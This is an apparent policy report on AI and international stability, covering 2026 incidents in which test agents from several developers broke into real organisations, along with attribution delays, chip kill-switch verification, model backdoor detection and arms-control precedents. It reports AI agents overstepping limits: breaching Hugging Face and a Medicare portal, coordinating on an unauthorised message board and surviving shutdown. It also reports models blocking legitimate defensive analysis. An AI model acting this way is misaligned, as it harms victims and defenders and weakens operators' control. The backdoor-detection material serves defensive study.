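OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while trying to find answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that studies AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face had defenders, who detected and stopped the intrusion. By then the agents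 had gained broad control of several groups of its machines, which took them under 13 hours according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face had already informed the police. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. The two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident only on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords that its own investigation had found. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility the following day.

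Hugging Face learned who had attacked it about a week after the breach ended, largely because the attacker's owner, OpenAI, contacted it. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, an honest OpenAI executive would have mistakenly denied any involvement.

A week is quick for an investigation of this kind, but the Cuban missile crisis lasted only 13 days. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American missile contractor during a confrontation over Taiwan, American leaders might have to respond to a sincere Chinese denial before anyone in China had discovered what the agents had done.

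The warnings OpenAI missed would make such a denial harder to believe. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its staff saw suspicious activity on 27 June, linked it to the cybersecurity test and decided they did not need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as one of several signals that the company failed to act on. A rival government that obtained those records could easily conclude that OpenAI had permitted the activity rather than negligently failed to stop it.

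OpenAI also took time to stop the agents. It began containing them on 20 July and by 23 July believed it had shut down every job that used the responsible model family, but it found another copy running on 29 July. If a government demanded that a rival halt such a system at once, the rival might agree in good faith and still miss a copy.

Hugging Face responded cooperatively. When OpenAI (2026) admitted its part, it quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who was grateful for the collaboration. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to models for improving its defences. Both are American companies in the same industry, the breach had not destroyed anything, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts for download. An intruder who had altered a popular model there could have reached thousands of organisations, some of which might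 have responded less cooperatively.

During the crisis, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, which it ran on its own machines. It now advises others to test such a model before they need it. The suppliers had not meant to cut anyone off, but a military cyber unit that relied on the same services could lose their help during an attack for the same reason.

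### Telling the victim

The discovery at OpenAI prompted other developers to look for similar breaches. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. The test instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and they mostly assumed the real targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic found the breaches within two days of starting to look, told the victims three days later and published an account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

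Claude put a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them was a security company's scanner, though Claude had not targeted that company. An unintended victim like this would find it hard to guess the attacker's motive.

Google took longer to go public. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May during tests by Irregular, the outside evaluator also involved in Anthropic's cases. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google made sure the victims knew, but the public learned only in September, from the *Wall Street Journal*. Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because the model had stopped each time without doing damage. Its statement also emphasized the model's restraint. That would do little to reassure a government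 that found the intrusion first and could not know the intruder would stop.

Meta has also disclosed a breach linked to Irregular's tests, but gave few details. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports its position that the model neither escaped from a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack. The article also reports that Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident.

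In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into a government data portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June and read statistics that were not public. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened, when it emailed a publicly listed address. The company says the agent saw no personal health records.

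Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to establish more facts before contacting anyone, and now thought it better to share even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email. Agents had accessed at least five federal and state government websites.

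Australia treated the breach as a company's carelessness rather than an act by the United States. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed. Officials set up a task force, reviewed government computer security and began to consider whether to make reporting of AI incidents compulsory and whether the company had broken the law. Australia is an American ally and wants investment from AI companies, so it had good reason to accept that the breach was an accident. India might be less willing to accept the same explanation from a Chinese company, especially if notice of the breach came twelve weeks late in an email to a general enquiries address. A dedicated channel for reporting incidents would at least get the notice to the right people.

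| Case | Role of AI | When the victim noticed | When the victim learned who was responsible | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | None | Months or longer after the damage began | Suspected from 2010; no official admission | Kept enriching and built up its hacking forces |
| Syrian air defences (reported) | None | During the raid | Within a day | No retaliation |
| RQ-170 | None | When the operators lost the drone | Within days, if Iran's claim is true | Asked for it back |
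| North Korean missiles (disputed) | None | Unknown | Press report in 2017 | Kept testing |
| Viasat | None | At once | Official attribution after 75 days | Condemned Russia and replaced the modems |
| Amazon data centres | Possibly among the services hit | At once | Quickly, in an open war | Moved customers elsewhere |
| Hugging Face | Attacker | Within days | A week after the breach ended | Informed the police, then worked with OpenAI |
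| Anthropic's three victims | Attacker | Two had noticed nothing when told | Late July, for breaches from April onwards | Two worked with Anthropic on repairs |
| Google's three victims | Attacker | Not reported | Late July at the earliest, for breaches in May | Not reported |
| Australian Medicare portal | Attacker | Not before OpenAI's email | After 84 days | Task force, inquiry and possible new rules |

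### The missing cases

None of these operations is known to have started a war. That agrees with the larger studies of cyber incidents that Schneider reviews, and with the argument that such operations encourage restraint. But the known cases are a skewed sample, and there are too few of them to estimate the risk of escalation. Only four (Stuxnet, the Syrian raid, the captured drone and the North Korean tests) involved one state acting against another outside an open war. Four cases without escalation can't statistically rule out a true escalation rate as high as one in two, though nobody thinks the rate is anywhere near that high.

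The known cases leave out successful secret operations, because their victims never found them. The 2026 breaches give an unusual indication of how many there may be, since the agents' owners searched their own logs and reported what they found. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for more. Intelligence agencies also keep records of their intrusions, but they do not notify the victims.

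Including undiscovered operations would make the record look calmer in one way, because a government can't retaliate for an intrusion it doesn't know about. But some of these operations may be implants meant for use in a future war, which haven't yet affected stability. Others may already have done harm that nobody recognises. For example, if a government stood firm in a dispute because it didn't know its enemy could disable its forces, historians would probably describe a failure of diplomacy and never learn about the malware.

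Attackers also choose their victims. A government will usually call off an operation it expects to start a war, so the operations that go ahead tend to be the ones that seemed safe. Israel, for example, could expect Syria to hold back in 2007. The calm that followed is evidence that attackers can often judge which victims will tolerate an attack, but much weaker evidence that a randomly chosen victim would. AI agents that attack without being ordered to don't make this judgement. They might break into a nuclear laboratory as readily as a health portal, so victims may not show the same restraint if that restraint depends on attackers choosing their targets carefully.

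Of these cases, only North Korea might involve nuclear-armed rivals in a crisis, and the sabotage there may never have happened. Lindsay expects intrusions into nuclear command systems to come mainly from other nuclear powers, since an attacker would want its own nuclear forces to fall back on if the victim found out. He thinks the danger would be greatest when two nuclear powers were already close to war.

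The Cold War gives one hint of how a nuclear power might react to the threat of being disabled. Warsaw Pact officials learned through espionage about Canopy Wing, an alleged American plan to blind Soviet command systems. Lindsay quotes them as saying it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". The Soviet Union did not attack, but in the mid-1980s it brought Perimeter into service, a partly automatic system meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed Soviet leaders. Nobody has shown that Canopy Wing led to Perimeter, but fear of being disabled can encourage dangerous fallbacks of this kind.

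## Technical evidence on verifying shutdown and takeover capabilities

A government worried about the security of its AI systems would like to check whether its suppliers and rivals can disable them or take them over, and a government with nothing to hide might be glad to help. How much they can verify depends on what they are trying to check.

### Four claims to check

Suppose state B's army plans its supplies with a model and chips from companies in state A. B might want to verify four claims: that the off switch described in the contract works, that only the people named in the contract can use it, that nobody has built in a hidden switch, and that A's hackers have no way into the system.

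Anyone who holds an off switch can show that it works by using it. Anthropic did this when it turned off two models worldwide in June 2026, though it didn't intend a demonstration. One success doesn't guarantee that a switch will work on ten thousand machines, but the parties can repeat the test on machines they pick at random.

To show that only named people can use the switch, A has to account for every copy of the cryptographic key that operates it. The parties could split the key so that using it requires an officer from each country. But copying a key leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who finds it in its safe can't tell whether somebody has a copy.

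Hidden switches are harder to rule out because they could be in the model, the software, the circuits or the firmware (the basic program built into a chip), and the inspector doesn't know which. Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible. Even a code of eight typed characters, or 64 bits, has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a machine testing a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years.

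The hardest claim to verify is that A's hackers have no way into B's system, because much of the evidence is outside that system, in what A knows, such as a list of software flaws or a stolen password. A flaw looks the same whether or not A has found it. The claim can also become false overnight, given how quickly AI models broke into AISI's simulated networks.

| Claim | Best available evidence | What could still be wrong |
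|---|---|---|
| The known switch works | Turning off machines chosen at random | The owner may later modify or disconnect a machine |
| Only named people can use it | A key split between the parties, with a log of each use | Someone may have copied the parts |
| No hidden switch exists | Inspection of the design, the model and a sample of chips | Inspectors may not recognise a well-hidden feature |
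| A rival has no way in | Break-in attempts by the owner's own testers | The rival may know a flaw the testers missed, or find one tomorrow |

Unfortunately, the claims that are hardest to check concern secret capabilities, which are the ones Gartzke and Lindsay consider most dangerous.

### Where a chip is

Much of the practical work on verifying AI hardware concerns the narrower question of which country a chip is in. American officials want to know whether chips sold to a company in Malaysia, for example, have ended up in China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the most promising method was to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message.

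A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

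Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. An honest reply could arrive after little more than 3 milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, so a reply within 10 shows that the chip isn't there. A reply after 30 milliseconds shows much less, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a congested Malaysian network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. A dishonest operator can add delay but can't make a signal outrun physics. (Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a good radio link could gain some distance.)

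The method locates whatever device holds the key, which may not be the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the key. A smuggler could then ship the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the messages. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences instead, and they re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

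Researchers have tested location checks on real chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary version worked on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing the technique. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* describes a method that combines timing with a physical fingerprint. Using 167 public landmarks, the method placed an older Nvidia chip, the V100, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all eleven decoys. It narrowed the position of a newer B200 to 44 km. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour.

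A location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, for whom, or whether it has a hidden switch. For example, a customer in Beijing can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass. The check can also help create a switch. If the manufacturer makes a chip stop working whenever it fails the check, anyone who can block the replies or shut down the landmarks can disable it, and accidental damage to a cable, such as from a ship's anchor, might do the same.

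### What a chip is running

Attestation is a cryptographic proof, issued by hardware, of which software or model is running on it. Nvidia offers a version for its two latest generations of data-centre chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The chip signs measurements of its firmware and settings with a key tied to that device. A program on the customer's machine collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's verification service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware. The customer gets a pass or fail result daily or on request.

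This check can detect an intruder who replaces the firmware after the chip has left the factory, because the measurements would no longer match. But if Nvidia, or a spy working there, had put a kill switch in the official firmware, every chip would still pass. Passing means only that the firmware is what Nvidia intended, which may not reassure a foreign army that distrusts Nvidia.

Attestation can also cover the model itself. A computer can reduce a model's file to a short number, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's parameters, and suitable hardware can sign the hash. Inspectors could later confirm that an army is still running the model they examined. Attestation doesn't show whether their examination was adequate, and they would have to repeat it after every update.

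*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that the H100 appears to have protection against firmware rollback, in which someone reloads an old version of the firmware, perhaps because it has a known flaw. It also finds that this protection is probably not secure enough for an international agreement, so states might have to wait for new chips.

### China's questions to Nvidia

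At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about the alleged backdoor.

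Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied within days in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that Nvidia's chips contain any of these things and argued that they never should, because a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government its own way to read messages. Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with it, and it made users trust the technology less.

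The argument about hackers is strong, since nobody can guarantee that only the intended government will ever hold the key. Nvidia's denial is harder to assess. Its foreign customers need to trust its chips, which gives it a reason not to build in a kill switch, but also a reason to deny one that Washington had secretly required. Reber's career might not reassure Beijing either. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) mentions that he used to work in cybersecurity for the US government. The Chinese regulator also had a motive beyond security, since suspicion of American chips helps Chinese chipmakers.

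Documents could not have proved that Nvidia's chips lacked a kill switch. Nvidia could show the regulator a design without one, but it would then have to prove that the factory had followed the design and that the design contained no disguised feature. Anthropic had an easier task when it denied having a switch for the Pentagon's copy of Claude, because the government could examine how the model was installed on government systems.

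Nvidia's later behaviour complicates its assurances. In the 2025 post, it accepted monitoring tools as long as they were optional and under the user's control. Its own monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, initially met those conditions. Nvidia said customers could choose to install the software, which would read data from their chips but could not change how the chips worked. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that the software could also use communication delays to work out what country a chip was in.

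Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections. Nvidia had not disclosed what would happen to a company that refused.

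If the software still only reads data, it isn't a kill switch, and Nvidia has published the code for the part that runs on customers' machines. But the software was voluntary when it launched in 2025 and became compulsory for many foreign customers about a year later. A Chinese official could reasonably ask how long Nvidia would keep its other promises under pressure from Washington.

### The Chip Security Act

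Some of that pressure comes from the U.S. Congress. The *Chip Security Act* (2025) aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. It was introduced in the House on 15 May, a week after a Senate version and more than two months before China summoned Nvidia.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have a mechanism for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft of the revised text, lists regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, and location checks using landmark servers. It also allows other mechanisms that the commerce secretary chooses. None of the named mechanisms turns a chip off, and a kill switch wouldn't serve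 the stated purpose of finding out where a chip has gone. But because the list is open-ended, it leaves room for suspicion that a kill switch could be added.

Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, planned a related bill that went further and would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. For a foreign army using such chips, that would be a disabling capability. It would act more slowly than an instant off switch, because a chip that was already running might continue until its next restart, but the army probably could not avoid restarting its computers during a long campaign.

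Accounts of the Chip Security Act's progress differ, partly because some are out of date. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (CBO, 2026), by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so the Chip Security Act was not law.

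Critics attack it from opposite sides. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. If Foster is right, the trade group's public statements were not reliable evidence of what Nvidia could build.

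The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, thinks the bill is too weak. It lets the Commerce Department choose inspections instead of location checks, and the inspections need only be "periodic". A smuggler could therefore learn the schedule and return the chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but her point about predictable inspections doesn't depend on any. Staffing may be another weakness. CBO expects writing the rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress to take the equivalent of ten full-time employees.

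### Chips that rivals could both trust

Customers who rely on Nvidia's checks have to trust Nvidia. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) look for a design that rival states could trust without trusting each other. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would place a small "guarantee processor" alongside an AI chip. This processor could prove what the chip had done and enforce rules about what the chip may do. For example, it might let the chip run a hospital's model but block it from joining a training run above an agreed size. A secure enclosure around both would disable the device if it detected tampering.

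The two states would first have to agree on a design. They could adapt an open-source project such as OpenTitan, but either state might still fear that it contained subtle weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Designing a new system together, with each side justifying every choice, would make it harder to hide deliberate weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors could check the processor's logic fairly thoroughly, but that the enclosure would be harder to check because the science of physical defences is less mature.

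If the states couldn't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and every output would have to pass through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie argue that each processor would then block backdoors in the other. This seems right for takeover, since B's processor would detect the mismatch if A's gave the chip a forbidden instruction. But it makes disabling easier, because if A has hidden a trigger that makes its own processor give a wrong answer, A can lock all of B's chips.

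Aarne and Petrie raise a similar danger themselves. They consider letting each bloc build the physical enclosures for the other's chips, since each would have good reason to make them hard to break. They reject this for the guarantee processor because one bloc could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

The rules would need updating as AI changed. Under the proposal, a group of approvers would have to agree to each update, so that no state could impose new rules alone. Updates would expire after a limited time but could be extended during a disagreement. A baseline set of rules would remain as a fallback.

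Whether this arrangement is itself a disabling capability depends on what the baseline permits. Suppose B's chips need a new update every six months and A can veto it. If the baseline lets B carry on with ordinary work, A's refusal only stops the rules from changing. If the baseline permits almost nothing, A can disable B's AI by withholding approval, and B may be tempted to act before the current update expires. A more permissive baseline would be better for stability but would make limits on dangerous AI harder to enforce.

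Aarne and Petrie described flexHEGs in 2025 as a proposed technology. Companies already sell some of the parts, such as security modules and tamper-resistant casings, mostly for commercial customers who face weaker attackers than a hostile state.

Building the chips would need almost as much scrutiny as designing them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors from each bloc watch the factories and closely examine about one in a thousand finished devices. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would catch at least one 63% of the time. By the same formula, the chance is about 95% for 3,000 altered devices but less than 10% for 100. Sampling would rarely prevent the theft of a model, which might require only one compromised chip. It would work better against a saboteur who wants to disable a whole army's computers. Aarne and Petrie would also assign devices to customers at random,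 so that a saboteur couldn't send the altered ones to a chosen victim.

These percentages assume that inspectors recognise an altered device when they examine it. If the flaw is in the approved design, every sample will contain it and still match the design.

Another approach avoids trusting any shared processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes splitting the light in the optical cables that connect a cluster to the outside, so that a separate facility can later check records of the traffic. A gateway would remove signals hidden in the timing of messages. This is meant to stop a state from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the cluster, without anyone having to search the chips for hidden circuits. But if all the traffic has to pass through a gateway, an attacker who can stop it can cut off the cluster. The only cost the paper discusses is that of developing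 a demonstration device.

### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Even flawless chips could run a model with a backdoor. An inspector with a copy of the model can read all its parameters, but these are billions of unlabeled numbers. The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to give the model many inputs and watch what it does, but standard tests may reveal nothing, as the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues showed.

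Running more tests gives inspectors only limited assurance that a model has no hidden trigger. If they try 10,000 typical requests and see nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than three in 10,000 requests of that kind. But an attacker would send the trigger deliberately, and it may be a string of characters that no honest user would ever type.

Inspectors can learn more from a model's training data and internal activity. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and studying the model's internal features. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This is encouraging for an army inspecting a model it trained itself, but less so for a treaty, because a state would be reluctant to give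 a rival both its military model and its training data. The teams also knew there was something to find, which inspectors might not.

A discovered backdoor is strong evidence, since inspectors can trigger it in front of witnesses. If inspectors find nothing, their methods may have missed a backdoor. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, conclude that the study of models' inner workings can't yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive. Even better tools may miss some backdoors. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain simple kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient method will detect, even with full access to the model. Nobody has proved this full-access result for large language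 models, but inspectors can't assume that they could find every backdoor.

A clean inspection can also do harm if a government trusts the result too much. An army that believes its model has no backdoors may stop practising its fallback, which would leave it worse off than an army that never inspected its model and stayed suspicious.

### Why missiles were easier to inspect

Arms-control inspectors have solved a seemingly similar problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the two looked identical from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off neutrons in different patterns. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons, with little disruption to the troops who operated them.

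Neutron measurements worked because the inspectors knew the two possibilities in advance and each produced a different physical signal. The Soviet Union could repaint a missile, but it couldn't easily make three warheads emit neutrons like one. A dormant backdoor in an AI system need not produce any signal or change the system's behavior until it is triggered. Inspectors looking for one also have no example of the forbidden object to compare against, whereas missile inspectors had the SS-20.

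Even the neutron test could identify only the missile in front of the inspectors, and could not show that no others were hidden elsewhere. States relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for those. Location checks have the same limit, because they cover registered chips but miss any that a smuggler never connects to the network.

Timing a chip's reply is the AI technique closest to the neutron test, because it relies on a physical limit that the chip's owner can't change. Unplugging a cable is another physical test, and it bears directly on shutdown. If B's army runs its planning model for 30 days in a sealed room with no cable or radio link to the outside, and the model doesn't fail, B knows the model can work without A's servers for at least that long. B can do this test without A's cooperation or a copy of A's designs.

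The test would miss a licence that expires on day 31 or a backdoor that waits for a particular phrase in a supply request. It would also reveal little about a system that must stay connected, such as a drone fleet that takes orders by radio. But a supplier's threat to cut off access to its servers would frighten B less, since B would know it had at least a month to find a replacement.

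## The record of agreements and the limits it suggests

Inspectors can't prove that a rival has no secret way into an AI system. States had a similar problem with earlier weapons, and sometimes they kept the weapons but agreed on what they would and wouldn't do with them. Some of these agreements held for decades, but hackers violated at least one almost as soon as states had endorsed it.

### Agreements about conduct

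In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement that capped their long-range missile launchers. The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, so each side checked on the other with its own satellites and radars, which the texts call "national technical means of verification". Both texts bar each country from interfering with the other's means of verification.

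This pledge is the closest precedent for a ban on disabling a rival's AI, because both countries kept the means to break it. The Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons on its own targets in the 1970s and early 1980s, and an American fighter shot down an old American satellite in 1985. There is no public evidence that either country ever disabled one of the other's satellites.

A false alarm strained the pledge in autumn 1975, when something dazzled the infrared sensors of American satellites over the Soviet Union. Press reports blamed Soviet lasers, but the US government concluded that the light came from fires along broken gas pipelines. The ABM Treaty had also set up a joint commission where either side could raise such worries, including those about unintended interference. A companion promise not to hide weapons from satellites caused more trouble. In the 1980s the United States accused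 the Soviet Union of breaking a later version of that promise by encrypting the signals its missiles sent back during tests.

The pledge probably lasted because both sides gained from it. A country that can watch its rival's missile fields has less reason to fear a surprise attack, which makes the rival safer too. By the same reasoning, a country has some reason to want the AI model that checks its enemy's missile warnings to work properly. It has no such reason to protect a model that directs drones against it, so a ban on interfering with either would be harder to keep.

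The American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after years in which their ships had harassed and sometimes hit each other. The agreement barred captains from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships in mock attacks, and required each side to warn of exercises that might endanger shipping. It did not limit the number of warships or their weapons, and it provided for no inspectors. Each navy recorded its encounters with the other and brought its complaints to a yearly meeting of officers.

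In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall. The agreement did not stop every collision. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to be there, but neither side fired.

Horowitz proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" on the same model, under which states would share information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. He suggests building on existing US–Chinese talks about incidents at sea. His proposal is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival, such as notification, a hotline or an inspection.

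A duty to report a loss of control might be the most useful provision such an agreement could include. Suppose an intruder takes over one of state A's drones and sends it towards one of state B's ships. If A warns B in time, B can shoot the drone down without blaming A. But A would have to admit that somebody had broken into its drones, and it may be less willing to tell B than any other country.

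The record is much worse for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior online. One is that states should not break international law by intentionally damaging infrastructure that serves the public. The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the group's report on 23 December 2015. That day, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out.

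Cyberattacks are harder to trace than collisions at sea, so a government that denies carrying one out may never have to answer for it. The UN norm also has no regular meeting like the one where naval officers review complaints, and each state decides which of its own systems count as critical. A ban on attacking AI systems would have the same weaknesses unless states added provisions to address them.

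In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees this as a sign that even these rivals share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends. Nothing public suggests that either country has broken the agreement, but it has no means of verification, so outsiders probably wouldn't know. It is also narrow, because either country could comply and still let AI produce the warnings on which a human decides, or prepare to disable the other's command systems.

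The arms agreements of 1972 also capped missiles and missile defences, but their pledge not to interfere with satellites limited only conduct, as did the other three commitments. In the earlier invented example of two states with a strong power to disable each other's AI, a state gained by striking once it put the chance of being attacked above 0.14. A pledge can't raise that threshold, because both states keep the weapon, but if each believes the pledge and lowers its estimate of the danger from 0.2 to 0.1, neither attacks. One suspicious outage could push the estimate back to 0.2 within hours. Good fallbacks raise the threshold to 0.6, and they still work if the states stop trusting each other.

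### The US–Chinese channel for AI incidents

China and the United States held a dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington on 25 September, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

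The announcement left the details open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the hotline. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help but sees a harder problem. He finds it unclear how either government would prove that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents got into the other country's sensitive infrastructure.

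VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an agent that enters websites or other online systems in either country without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

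Triolo's trigger could generate hundreds of reports, given that OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents, and officials might stop reading them closely. Chan's trigger would keep the channel clear for emergencies, but it would exclude a quiet intrusion into a missile contractor's systems, which could easily look like preparation for war even though it does no immediate damage.

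Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Even then, the channel could pass on only what the companies knew, and OpenAI's slow investigations suggest this may be little at first. Officials could avoid a false denial by saying only that they have not yet found a connection, and could send corrections as the investigation continues.

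A channel is also useless if nobody answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Triolo thinks the AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The other side would learn something from each report of an escaped agent about what the agent can do and how it got out.

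US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced the next day that neither country would launch a major military operation without a human involved. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. The Chinese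 account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military operations.

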